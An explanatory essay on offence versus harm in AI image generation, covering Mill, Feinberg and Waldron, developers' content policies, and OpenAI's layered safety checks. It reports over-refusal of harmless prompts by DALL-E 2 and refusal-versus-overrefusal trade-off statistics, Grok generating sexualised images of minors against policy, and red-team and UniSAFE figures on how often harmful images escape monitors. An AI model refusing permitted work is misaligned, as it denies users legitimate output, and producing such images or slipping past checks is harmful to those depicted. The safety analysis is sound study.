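# Offence, stereotype and harm in AI-generated images: where developers draw the line

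## What separates an offensive image from a harmful one?

An image generator is an AI model that makes or edits pictures from written instructions, called prompts, sometimes with uploaded images. Companies that offer image generators to the public have to decide which prompts to refuse. The hard cases are requests for violent, hateful, stereotyped or humiliating pictures, since a user might want a massacre for the cover of a war novel or something to frighten an ex-colleague.

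Offence is an unpleasant reaction, such as disgust, shock or insult, in someone who sees an image or knows of it. Harm is a wrongful setback to someone's interests, such as safety, reputation, privacy or equal standing. Arguments about AI-generated images often confuse the two, but either can occur without the other. A realistic picture of a wound in a first-aid manual can disgust readers without harming anyone. A convincing fake of a shopkeeper taking a bribe could force the shop to close even if the image disgusts no one.

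Developers train an image generator on a very large collection of pictures paired with text, from which it learns which visual patterns go with which words. Many models then create a picture through diffusion, which means starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by the prompt at each step. A company can intervene at several points. It can remove material from the training data, so that the model draws some things badly or not at all. It can check the prompt and refuse or rewrite it. It can use a second model to check the finished picture, and withhold the picture if necessary. It can also mark the file as AI-made or moderate what people share on any gallery or social network it owns. The company loses most of this control with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Its choice of training data still has some effect, but users can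 partly undo that with further training.

### Mill's principle and Feinberg's two tests

The classic argument for treating harm and offence differently is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use its power over an adult against their will for one purpose only, "to prevent harm to others". He meant this to limit both legal penalties and "the moral coercion of public opinion". It is less clear whether the principle applies to a company that declines to generate an image, since a refusal compels nobody and the user can still draw the image themselves. But Mill also worried a good deal about informal pressure to conform, and that worry becomes relevant if a few firms supply the tool and all refuse the same things.

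Mill anticipated the objection that offending people harms them. In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, he wrote that many people treat any conduct they find distasteful as an injury to themselves. He answered that a person's feeling for their own opinion is not on a par with someone else's offence at their holding it, just as an owner's wish to keep a purse is not on a par with a thief's wish to take it. Mill wanted society to interfere only where there was definite damage or a definite risk of it. If conduct broke no specific duty and caused no perceptible hurt to any identifiable person, he thought society could tolerate it for the sake of freedom.

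Mill also thought the setting mattered. He would leave the press free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but would allow punishment for someone who gave the same opinion to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house, or handed it round there on a placard. He conceded that society may prohibit some acts in public because they violate good manners there, even though they directly injure only the person who does them. He had indecency in mind but chose not to discuss it at length.

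*Harm to Others* (1984), by the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, narrowed John Stuart Mill's concept of harm to acts that both set back a person's interests and wrong them. An illustrator who loses a commission to a better illustrator suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged her. Feinberg's *Offense to Others* (1985) then argued that the criminal law may sometimes prohibit conduct that falls short of harm.

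Robert Mark Simpson (2018) explains Feinberg's reasoning in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*. Feinberg used "offence" broadly, for disgust, shock, embarrassment, sensory aversion and affront to one's beliefs, because all of these seize a person's attention. He asked readers to imagine riding a bus to an important appointment while nearby passengers eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. Nobody's interests suffer in Feinberg's sense, but the rider cannot think about anything else and cannot reasonably be expected to get off. Like a neighbour's piercing noise, the experience takes away some of the person's liberty, which gives the state a reason to step in, though other reasons may outweigh it.

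Feinberg's second test is to weigh the seriousness of the offence against the value of the conduct to the person doing it and to everyone else, with spite counting against the conduct. The seriousness of the offence depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts, how many people would feel it, how easily they could avoid it, and whether they knowingly exposed themselves to it.

Feinberg was writing about criminal prohibitions, which are much more severe than a company's refusal, but his factors apply to both. They give little reason to refuse a prompt for a gory picture, since the only viewer asked for the gore and can close the window. They weigh more heavily against the picture if the model adds gore to an innocent prompt, or if someone sees the picture without choosing to.

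The two tests also need different evidence. People know when they are offended, but they can be harmed without knowing it. For example, an applicant may lose a job over a fabricated picture she has never seen. A company that counts complaints will therefore measure offence reasonably well but harm poorly.

Simpson separates raw offence, an instant flinch, from processed offence, which people replay and dwell on. A woman who unexpectedly sees a man's genitals flinches in much the same way whether he is a flasher or an athlete whose shorts have slipped, but how she feels an hour later depends on how she interprets what happened. Simpson grants that offence can restrict people's liberty but opposes regulating it, because he suspects that legal protection makes people more inclined to take offence. He presents this as a conjecture about law, and it would be a further guess to say that a company's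 content rules have the same effect.

### Waldron on equal standing

A racist poster that people can walk past, and that incites no particular attack, is hard to condemn on Mill's test. On Feinberg's, the verdict depends on the weighing. Jeremy Waldron defends laws against such posters in *Dignity and Defamation*, the text of lectures he gave in 2009. He recalls a man who went to prison in England in the late 1970s for covering the streets of Leamington Spa with posters of black Britons as apes. Waldron objects to the posters' attack on the dignity of the people portrayed, rather than to the disgust that passers-by no doubt felt. By dignity he means a social rank that people hold in common. *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the book he developed from the lectures, describes it as "one's status as an ordinary member of society in good standing".

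Waldron argues that a hateful poster can affect people's status by undermining what he calls assurance. In a decent society, people leave home in the morning reasonably confident that nobody will humiliate, terrorise or turn them away because of their race or religion. Nobody has to put up a sign saying that Muslims are welcome. This confidence is a public good that depends on what millions of people do, and mostly on what they refrain from doing. Because it goes unspoken, Waldron argues, a few hateful displays can damage it out of proportion to their number. The same displays also assure bigots that others share their views.

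Waldron distinguishes harm from offence. He would protect Muslims against a published allegation that they are all terrorists, but he would not protect the Prophet or the Koran against ridicule, however much it hurts. In his view, a newspaper cartoon that shows a religious leader as a terrorist causes offence, and the law should not restrict it. He admits that the distinction is hard to make, since fear, shame, insult and outrage usually occur together. It is even harder with pictures, because a drawing of a bearded man with a bomb often leaves open whether it is about a religion's founder or the family next door, which a sentence can specify.

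Waldron answers three versions of the free-speech objection. In one, the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker argues that respecting people's autonomy means letting them disclose their values in words, even where the law may stop them acting on those values. Waldron replies that this assumes words cannot do the damage that actions do, which is the point in dispute. In another, the law professor Geoffrey Stone objects that content-based restrictions distort public debate. Waldron accepts that they change it and says that is their purpose, much as governments regulate markets whose results they have reason to fear.

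In the most searching version of the objection, Ronald Dworkin argued that a majority may fairly impose an anti-discrimination law on racists only if the racists had their chance to speak against it, in whatever vile terms they liked. If they were silenced, the law loses its democratic justification. Waldron asks whether a British landlord may then turn away South Asian tenants because Britain also bans stirring up racial hatred. Dworkin conceded in correspondence that Britain may still enforce its discrimination laws, but with a "deficit in legitimacy". Waldron argues that such a deficit can be very small, for example if the law forbids people to call their fellow citizens vermin but leaves them free to argue, without abuse, that the races are unequal.

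That last reply works better for prose than for pictures. A writer can restate a hateful opinion in sober language and keep the gist, but it is not obvious what a sober version of an ape poster would look like. On the other side, Dworkin's argument is about states that punish speakers, and a company that refuses to draw a caricature does not punish anyone. Stone's worry applies more easily to companies, because if a few large firms refuse the same images, they could well change which pictures the public sees.

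Waldron's argument is weakest on evidence. He argues that visible hatred weakens assurance, but does not try to show that hate speech laws reduce violence or discrimination. He supports his claim with history, such as a historian's report that people in many parts of the United States still lowered their voices when they spoke about a cross burned nearby years before. Such evidence makes the mechanism believable, but it does not show how large the effect is or whether one more picture in a crowded online feed adds to it. Experiments on stereotyped images address part of this question.

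### Harm without a hateful author

Someone intended the message of each of these posters and crosses, but an image generator can demean a group without anyone intending it. AI researchers call this representational harm. In a 2017 paper on bias in machine learning, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished it from allocational harm, which occurs when people lose out on a job, loan or other good because of their group. Representational harm comes from the way a group is portrayed, which includes demeaning it, stereotyping it or leaving it out.

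In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) took 400 prompts written by people who are blind or have low vision and 400 by people with dwarfism, all describing how the writers wished to appear in everyday scenes. Three image generators turned these into 1,200 pictures for each community. Existing detectors, which screen finished pictures for hate, violence and sexual content, passed every one as safe. Disability experts then checked the pictures against guidelines drawn up for each community and found at least one listed fault in 32.2% of those for blind and low-vision people and 37.5% of those for people with dwarfism. The faults included blindfolds and mechanical eyes, and adults with dwarfism drawn as children or fantasy creatures.

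The percentages measure departures from the guidelines, not damage to anyone's interests, and a strict follower of Feinberg might call a misplaced blindfold an error or an insult rather than a harm. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that links portrayals of marginalised communities to how their members see themselves and how others see them, and links those perceptions to fewer opportunities in education and employment. If those links hold, representational harm helps to cause allocational harm. For example, an employer who has only ever seen people with dwarfism as entertainers may not picture one as an accountant. On Waldron's view, an attack on equal standing is already a harm, even if no one loses a job. The blindfold is still a harder case than the ape poster, because no person is expressing contempt.

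### Who gets hurt, and at what point

A complaint about an image is easier to judge once someone identifies the victim. The victim may be a real person shown in the image, whose privacy or reputation is at stake even if they never see it. It may be a viewer, who mostly suffers offence, although an image used as a threat does more than offend. It may also be the group portrayed, or people hurt by how someone uses the image, who need not appear in it or see it. Mill's corn dealer, for example, is indoors while the placard is passed around the mob. Similarly, an insurer's other customers are hurt when a driver claims for a dent that exists only in a generated photograph.

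The remedies therefore differ in whom they help. A content warning helps only viewers. Consent from the person depicted can resolve that person's complaint without resolving the group's.

Most of these injuries also require someone to share the picture and a viewer to come across it. Waldron says his concern is lasting, visible publication. The case for prohibiting pictures that stay on the maker's own computer is weak, for a reason Feinberg explained. A question sheet from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes the dilemma he put to people who would punish harmless acts that nobody witnesses. Either they rely on the offence principle, which offers little support when no one saw the act, or they tacitly rely on legal moralism, the doctrine that the law may punish conduct simply for being immoral. The main possible exception concerns the person depicted, since philosophers disagree about whether making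 a sexual deepfake wrongs its subject even if the maker never shows it to anyone.

A company whose model generates an image takes part in making it, but most of the harm comes from sharing it, which the company often cannot see. Mill discussed a similar problem with the sale of poisons. He suggested that the seller might record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, which would barely hinder an honest buyer but would make it much harder to misuse the poison undetected. A hidden watermark works on roughly the same principle, although it identifies the image as AI-made and need not identify the user. Mill also thought gambling must be tolerated, but he would not say whether a person should be free to keep a gambling house, since the keeper profits from promoting what society regards as an evil. A company that charges for images likewise has some financial interest in agreeing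 to make them.

### One caricature in four settings

Suppose a user asks for a caricature of an invented Chinese immigrant in the style of American posters of the 1880s, when Congress barred Chinese labourers from entering the country. The prompt could be identical in all four cases below, and a user who adds a reason may be lying.

In the first case, a teacher wants the picture for a history lesson on the exclusion laws. Some pupils will be upset, and they are a captive audience, which counts against the teacher on Feinberg's scale. The lesson's value counts heavily in the teacher's favour, and the teacher can warn the class beforehand. A pupil of Chinese descent sees an adult in authority identify the caricature as propaganda, which if anything supports the assurance Waldron cares about. The better objection is practical, since genuine posters survive in archives and a generated imitation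 is not evidence of what anyone drew in 1882. The imitation may also be shared outside the classroom without the teacher's explanation.

In the second case, the user keeps the picture in a private folder. The only viewer chose to look, the group's public standing is unaffected, and Mill would find no assignable person who has been hurt. Someone who learns of the folder may be disgusted, but if disgust were enough to show harm, any private sketchbook could be called harmful too. The company may still prefer not to generate such images, but that is a decision about its own conduct and needs a justification other than preventing harm.

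The third user posts the picture publicly with a caption saying that these people are back. Mill and Waldron would disagree about this case. Mill would treat the post like an opinion circulating in the press, to be answered but not suppressed, until somebody puts it in front of a crowd gathering outside a particular restaurant. Waldron would say the damage has already begun, because Chinese residents learn from the post that some of their neighbours reject them as equals, and those neighbours learn that they have allies. Considering offence settles very little, because the post reaches many people but most of them can scroll past it. Whether a company should count the post as harmful depends on how seriously the company takes Waldron's account of assurance. Even Waldron would judge the picture differently if the caption came from a museum.

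In the last case the user prints the picture and puts it through the letterbox of a Chinese neighbour. Almost nobody sees it, so Waldron's argument about the public environment applies less strongly than it did to the post. But nearly all of Feinberg's factors count against the user, because the offence is intense and deliberate, it reaches the victim at home, and the act has no value to weigh against it. Raphael Cohen-Almagor (2020), in *Taking profound offence seriously*, stresses the combination of an intention to offend and a target who cannot avoid the expression, and would also consider how often it happens and what is likely to follow. If the deliveries continue, or one of them includes a threat, the neighbour has lost some security at home, which is harm by any of these tests. If the user had given the model a photograph of the neighbour, the neighbour would also be the person depicted.

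## What do developers' written rules allow and forbid?

When OpenAI gave a first group of users its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, it prohibited them from creating, uploading or sharing images that were "not G-rated", according to the opening words of the content policy, which a writer for the Mozilla Foundation quoted. The American film industry gives a G rating to films containing nothing that would offend parents whose children are watching. The same sentence of the policy also prohibited images that could cause harm, but the G-rated requirement ruled out far more, including bloody battle scenes that could not hurt anyone.

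OpenAI reported early on, after users had made more than three million images, that it had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared publicly. Its reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations and deactivated the accounts, so most of the flags were false alarms. The figures leave out prompts that the filters refused, so they don't show how much harmless work the policy prevented.

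Users have complained that DALL-E 2 flagged seemingly harmless prompts, though their complaints don't show how often this happened. A Mozilla writer asked for "OpenAI's DALL-E 2 feelings for environmental degradation" and received a content policy warning. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Dall-E 2 false positives for content violations*, one user guessed that the word "virgins" had caused the rejection of a prompt about vestal virgins shopping for clocks at a flea market. Another asked for a New Yorker cartoon that played on Edward Hopper's painting *Nighthawks*, rephrased the request several times, and gave up after a warning about suspension.

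### Jang's case for a harm standard

When OpenAI built image generation into ChatGPT in March 2025, using its GPT-4o model, it also relaxed its rules. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that OpenAI was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing "real-world harm".

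Jang argues that people who work at an AI company should not decide what everyone else may create. After each launch, users find uses that the staff had not imagined, including some that seem obvious in hindsight. She also objects to a question staff often catch themselves asking, whether anyone really needs better memes when someone could use them to offend or hurt. She considers the question unfair from the start because it requires people to justify small everyday pleasures against a hypothetical worst case.

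Finally, Jang argues that companies rarely count the benefits lost when they withhold a capability, because nobody sees the ideas, inventions and friendly exchanges that would have come from it. Some people call such losses "invisible graveyards", a phrase she finds a bit too morbid. Broad restrictions always feel safest to the people imposing them, and she admits they are also the easiest to write.

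Jang says the staff pushed themselves to ask whether their discomfort with "offensive" content reflected their own opinions and preferences or a potential for real-world harm. Without clear guidelines, the model had been refusing requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian" and "make this person heavier". Jang says these refusals unintentionally implied that the traits themselves were offensive.

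The example shows that refusing is not always the neutral choice. A user who asks for Asian eyes and is refused learns that the company treats them as an insult, which comes close to the representational harm that a cautious policy is supposed to prevent. But a teenager could use the same words to mock a classmate by editing her photograph. In its later guidance, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI addressed that possibility by restricting what users do to other people rather than the trait itself. It told users not to edit images of any real individual without that person's explicit consent, and not to make images to harass anyone.

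Jang applied similar reasoning to hate symbols, which OpenAI would allow in educational or cultural contexts, and to public figures, who could ask the company not to depict them. She expected critics to accuse OpenAI of lowering its safety standards and answered that this would be unfair to the research and debate behind the change. She also justified the change on technical grounds, saying that better tools now let the company refuse more selectively. She ended with a saying passed on by a colleague, Jason Kwon, that ships are safest in the harbour and the safest model refuses everything, but that is not what ships or models are for. The saying is an argument against refusing everything, a policy hardly anyone defends, and is no help in deciding how much risk to accept.

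### The rules in force in late 2026

OpenAI merged its separate content policy into its general usage policies in February 2023. The current version, *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November and applies to users of its products. The company's summary of the latest changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), mentions clearer protections for children and teenagers but nothing new on violence, hatred or offence.

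A second document, the Model Spec, sets out how OpenAI (2025) wants its models to behave. The table uses the October 2025 text. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rules on gore, hatred or extremism in either update.

Google reworded its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) in December of that year and explained, in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, that it was simplifying the language and adding no new policies. Midjourney, which specialises in image generation, puts its rules in its undated *Community Guidelines*. SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, has an acceptable use policy for its services, including the chatbot Grok.

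| Company and document | General standard | Outright bans relevant to images | Exceptions for art, education, news or satire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, usage policies, effective 20 November 2026 | Safe and responsible use, with as much user control as possible | Threats, harassment and defamation; non-consensual intimate content; terrorism and violence, including hate-based violence; sexualising anyone under 18; using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity | None listed. OpenAI may exempt particular partners case by case |
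| OpenAI, Model Spec, text of 27 October 2025 | As much helpfulness and freedom as is safe and feasible | Hateful content about protected groups; praise or help for violent extremism | Erotica and extreme gore allowed where scientific, historical, news or artistic contexts make them appropriate; hatred and extremism only in critical, factual or educational treatments. Satire not named |
| Google, prohibited use policy, 17 December 2024 | Responsible, legal and safe use | Child sexual abuse; content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery, violent extremism, hate speech, harassment, insults or violence; sexually explicit content; impersonation meant to deceive | Google "may make exceptions" for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where public benefit outweighs harm. News and satire not named |
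| Midjourney, community guidelines, undated | "Safe For Work" | Gore and nudity; sexualised children; pictures of real people that could harass or defame them; inflammatory pictures of public figures; images for political campaigns | None listed |
| SpaceXSI, acceptable use policy, effective 14 August 2026 | Obey the law, act safely, do not harm people | Undressing real people or showing them in a sexual context; defamatory or false-light depictions; deceptive impersonation; sexualising children; pro-terrorist activity | None listed, and no specific ban on gore or hateful images |

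All four companies prohibit sexualised pictures of children and sexual pictures of real people made without their consent. They disagree most about pictures that are unpleasant to look at but have no obvious victim, such as a massacre on the cover of a war novel. Midjourney bans it under a definition of gore that includes blood, severed limbs and images of someone shooting or bombing a person, with no exception for novelists. The Model Spec would permit a restrained version, and probably a gory one if the artistic purpose is clear. Google might make an exception. SpaceXSI has no rule against the picture, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) warn that some features and prompts may lead to dialogue involving "coarse language, crude humor, sexual situations, or violence".

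These differences arise partly because Midjourney mostly lists forbidden subjects, while Google mostly describes effects and purposes. Midjourney's list is detailed enough to include people in showers and on toilets, so a moderator can often apply it by looking at the picture. Google prohibits content that "facilitates" violence or hatred, and prohibits impersonation only if the user means to deceive. This wording gives artists more freedom than a list of forbidden subjects, since a painting of a battle, for example, does not facilitate violence, but a moderator needs to know much more to apply it. Google also prohibits content that facilitates "the insulting of others", which, taken literally, covers a good deal of political cartooning. An artist would have to rely on an exception, which Google says it may grant but does not guarantee.

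Midjourney comes closest to an open offence standard. It bans content that people might view as racist, homophobic, disturbing or "in some way derogatory to a community". An earlier version of its guidelines used the film rating PG-13 as the general standard. Midjourney explains that its community is open by default and should be welcoming to as many people as possible, which is a sensible reason to keep shocking pictures out of a shared gallery, where people come across them without asking. But it also applies the rules to private and deleted images, where Feinberg's factors give an offence rule little support. Midjourney does not claim to apply Feinberg's factors, and describes itself as a small team whose decision-making "is not a democracy".

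OpenAI separates the two concerns more clearly by ranking instructions in the Model Spec. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. They include the bans on hateful content and support for violent extremism. The rule on erotica and extreme gore is one level down. OpenAI can vary it between products or age groups, and it has exceptions for context. The rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals is lower still, and a user can switch it off. For example, if a short, balding professor asks for jokes at his own expense, the model should supply them. In general, users may choose to be offended themselves but may not have the model demean a protected group. There is an explicit artistic exception for a gory painting, but a novelist who wants a racist poster for an invented dictatorship has to argue that the picture is critical or educational.

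Another OpenAI exception lets the model transform restricted or sensitive material that the user supplies, for example by translating or summarising it. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the material, so the extra risk is minimal. That reasoning suits a moderator who needs a paragraph of hateful text translated, but it would apply poorly to many photographs, because editing a picture of a colleague to show them naked creates an image the user did not already have. OpenAI does not let this exception override its other policies.

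Until 2026 OpenAI also applied a stricter standard to sharing content than to making it. Its July 2025 guidance described extra rules for the feed in Sora, its video product, where people saw what strangers had made. OpenAI removed realistic graphic violence, "extremely offensive language" and content that stigmatised body types from the feed to keep it enjoyable for a broad audience. Feinberg's factors would also put an offence rule on the feed. Sora closed on 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

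A model can also produce images that its developer's written rules forbid. In early January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok had created and published sexualised images of minors, although xAI's policy already banned such images.

### Problems with a harm standard

To apply Jang's standard, a company has to decide which images cause harm before it can see how most of them will be used. The same humiliating caricature can be shown in a history lesson or put in a neighbour's letterbox. OpenAI describes much the same problem in the Model Spec with spam and scams, which it finds hard to prevent through the model's behaviour "because they are about how content is used after it is generated".

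The phrase "potential for real-world harm" is also vague, so someone has to choose a threshold between any potential for harm and good evidence of it. Nearly any picture of a person has some potential for harm, so a strict reading would bring back the blanket refusals. If the company instead waits for good evidence, it will have none when it launches something new, which is when Jang's team had to set its policy.

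Jang asks staff to set aside their preferences and look for harm, but someone also has to decide what "harm" means. Mill and Waldron, for example, would define it differently. Her test is still useful for catching plain squeamishness, as it did with the requests about eyes and weight. It is much less useful for hateful pictures, because the disagreement there is about what harm is.

A harm standard may also favour harms that are easy to see. A woman who finds a fabricated nude of herself can identify the picture, the injury and often the culprit. Stereotypes have no such person to complain about them, and the detectors that Xu and colleagues tried missed every fault that the disability experts found. Usage policies are also badly suited to stereotyping because they govern what users do. A user who asks for a picture of a blind commuter has done nothing wrong if the model adds a blindfold.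 Midjourney acknowledges that harmless prompts sometimes produce unsafe pictures, and asks users to delete them.

Jang is right that a company seldom notices the good things its refusals prevent. But she asks readers to give weight to these unseen benefits while describing the harms that refusals might prevent as hypothetical. Harms can go unseen too, and a fair assessment would include both unseen benefits and unseen harms, though neither is easy to measure.

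OpenAI may also have had commercial and political reasons for the change. In *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, the news site The Decoder suggested that Jang's account was probably incomplete. Competitors were becoming more permissive, and Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images. AI companies in the United States were also under political pressure to be "less woke". The Decoder offers this as context and has no inside evidence about OpenAI's motives. Even if these pressures did influence OpenAI, Jang's argument could still be sound.

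Commercial interest suggests that companies will tend to refuse too little. A company that refuses too much loses customers and hears from them, whereas refusing too little often harms people who are not customers. Companies also face some pressure to refuse more, since OpenAI lists protection from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals in the Model Spec. That pressure is strongest for pictures likely to cause a scandal or a lawsuit, which tend to be those with an identifiable victim.

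### Three replies

Jang's main reply to uncertainty is that the company can learn. She expects the policies to change and says that updating them in response to real use "isn't failure". According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), public feedback, problems found in testing, new products and changes in safety policy lead to revisions, which anyone at the company can propose. OpenAI compares the arrangement to a constitution with case law, in which general principles cannot settle every case in advance and changes to published rules must be made openly.

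Learning from use corrects excessive caution better than it corrects excessive permissiveness. A user whose harmless prompt fails knows at once and can complain, as the DALL-E 2 users did. The people in a harmful picture may never learn that it exists, and if they do, the company learns of the harm only after it has happened. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (January 2026) reported that xAI had restricted image generation for most users on X, but only after Grok had produced undressed images of women and children. Learning from use is therefore easier to defend where a mistake does little harm and can be reversed, as with a tasteless cartoon that depicts no real person, than where it exposes a real person.

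Another reply appeals to users' freedom, particularly from one company's taste. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed Jang's post for this reason. He felt that a couple of years earlier, when only OpenAI had models worth using, San Francisco's cultural values, which he largely shared, were being pushed on the whole world. OpenAI similarly says of the Model Spec that if it trained models to follow or ignore instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

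Willison also observes that competition has since broken this dominance. That weakens the case against any single strict company, because an illustrator who finds Midjourney too restrictive can use another company's tool. Mill's worry about conformity applies only if the large companies all refuse the same things, and their rules on gore, at least, clearly differ. The appeal to freedom is strongest for pictures that affect only the person who asked for them. It is much weaker for a picture of a neighbour, whose freedom and safety are also at stake and who has not agreed to the company's terms of service.

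The third reply is to set stricter rules for minors. The G rating protected children by holding adults to the same limits, and a company that can tell adults from children has less need to do that. Jang says that whenever a decision involved younger users, OpenAI chose the stronger protection. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec and described extra care with graphic or explicit content and with body image. Its usage policies now prohibit exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content and shaming them for their appearance. A request to make a classmate look heavier could break the rule against shaming, even though the same edit to a picture of a consenting adult would be fine. SpaceXSI makes a weaker commitment: it accepts users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission and promises safeguards for them "as required by applicable law".

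For children, OpenAI reverses the burden of proof that Jang set for adults, so nobody has to show that a gory picture would harm a particular 14-year-old. This is reasonable, since children are less able to judge what they are asking for, and an adult can still get the picture. But it depends on knowing the user's age. The protections OpenAI described in December 2025 applied to people who said they were under 18 when they signed up, and to accounts with parental controls. A child who claimed to be an adult and whose parents had set no controls would not have been covered.

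## How does a rule become a decision on a single request?

Besides guessing a user's age, OpenAI's software has to judge from a few lines of text, and perhaps an uploaded image, whether a bloody picture is meant to illustrate a book or to threaten someone. OpenAI makes these judgements with a safety stack, meaning layers of checks on the prompt, any uploaded image and the finished picture.

A novelist might ask ChatGPT for a book cover that shows soldiers standing over dead villagers beneath the banner of an invented fascist party, and upload a photograph of a real street as the setting. OpenAI probably allows some version of this. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), released with GPT-4o's built-in image generation, describes a policy that generally permits violence in artistic and fictional work but aims to prevent photorealistic, graphic violence "in certain contexts". The policy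 also permits hateful symbols if the picture doesn't clearly praise an extremist cause, on terms similar to the Model Spec's. The novelist's request is therefore borderline, and the answer depends on how real the blood looks and whether the banner reads as an endorsement.

### The request, step by step

OpenAI influenced the cover long before the novelist typed anything, by choosing the model's training data. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes classifiers (programs that sort material into categories) that help keep harmful or sensitive images out of that data.

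Once the novelist sends the request, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before the image generator receives anything. In the 2025 version, ChatGPT's own chat model made this first check. A monitor, which is a separate model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies and a user's intent, then examines the text and the uploaded photograph and can stop the process. If it finds no violation, the generator makes the cover, and the monitor inspects the result before the novelist sees it. A cover that passes carries provenance data, meaning metadata or a hidden watermark showing that AI made it.

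For the 2025 launch, OpenAI prohibited edits to photorealistic images of children and built a classifier to recognise them. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier identified 97% of the photorealistic images of children, but 20% of the images it labelled as showing a child did not. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, which is sensible but means that some young-looking adults can't edit pictures of themselves.

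Uploads also create a problem that neither a text check nor an image check can solve alone, because a harmless instruction and a harmless photograph can combine into a harmful picture. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UniSAFE* by seeking the same harmful pictures through different kinds of request. GPT-5 produced a violating image in 26.4% of cases from text alone, 29.0% when editing one image and 34.8% when combining images. Gemini 2.5's rate rose from 44.0% with text alone to 51.6% with editing, but did not rise with combining. The Gemini 2.5 stack analyses prompts and input images together for malicious edits, which OpenAI did not list as a separate step in April.

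OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) gives the clearest account of what each layer contributes. OpenAI ran 3,112 adversarial prompts, designed to produce forbidden images, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the resulting images broke the rules. The prompt check would have caught 529 of these and the image check 598. Together they would have caught 658 and missed 27. If the two checks had failed independently, about 20 images would have escaped both, so they may share a few blind spots.

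Of the 685 violating images, the prompt check caught only 60 that the image check missed. That is a reason to be lenient with prompts, since the monitor can still check the picture. A prompt is also a poor guide to what the model will draw. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes training an image classifier on labels taken from prompts, and reports that prompts flagged as unsafe produced safe images often enough to make the labels unreliable. DALL·E 3 also used word blocklists, informed by OpenAI's work on DALL·E 2, which makes it more plausible that the word "virgins" got the flea-market picture blocked.

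The novelist might also receive a tamer cover instead of a refusal. Images 2.0 has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it draws, and OpenAI trained it to turn forbidden requests into safe ones. In this mode, the share of violating images fell from 22.0% to 6.7%, but the checks caught a smaller proportion of them, so the share that escaped was almost the same in both modes, at a little under 0.9%. A cover with smoke and empty boots might suit the novelist or ruin the idea, and a company can't tell which by counting only refusals.

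### What filtering did to pictures of women

Data filtering is the bluntest layer because it takes effect before anyone makes a request. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company tried to keep DALL-E 2 from drawing graphic violence and sex by training classifiers to find such images and removing them from the training data. OpenAI set the classifiers to remove too much rather than too little, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

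OpenAI then trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the filtered and the unfiltered data. The filtered model drew less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men. A possible reason is that filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in more sexualised contexts, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

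The remedy was to give more weight to the kinds of image that the filters had removed at higher rates. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so counting every dog twice during training restores the balance.

OpenAI applied the same idea without having to choose the categories by hand. It trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered collections, to estimate which collection a given image came from. The weight of each image is then

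weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image).

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered collection, the weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak so that it would pick up broad kinds of image rather than relearn the filter's exact decisions. After reweighting, one of the two words was 1% less frequent than before filtering, and the other was 1% more frequent.

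This fix removes the bias that the filter added but not the bias already in the data, so the model could still draw more male chief executives than female ones. Caption words are also only a proxy for what the model draws. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters on sexual and violent images and relied more on narrow filters for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, partly because the broad filters had removed images of women. A rule against sexual pictures had unintentionally made women scarcer in pictures of ordinary life, which is closer to representational harm than to anything the rule was meant to prevent.

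### How many harmless requests is one violation worth?

In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI scored its stack on two measures. The first, not_unsafe, is how often the system avoids producing an image that violates policy. The second, not_overrefuse, is how often it avoids refusing a request that the company's rules allow. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A system that refused everything would score 1 on not_unsafe and 0 on not_overrefuse.

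Many of the test prompts came from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system break its rules. OpenAI scored its safeguards first with only the checks on prompts and finished images, then with the chat model's refusals added. On the human-written tests for violent, abusive or hateful images, adding those refusals raised the score for avoiding unsafe output (not_unsafe) from 0.914 to 0.952 and lowered the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals (not_overrefuse) from 0.917 to 0.795.

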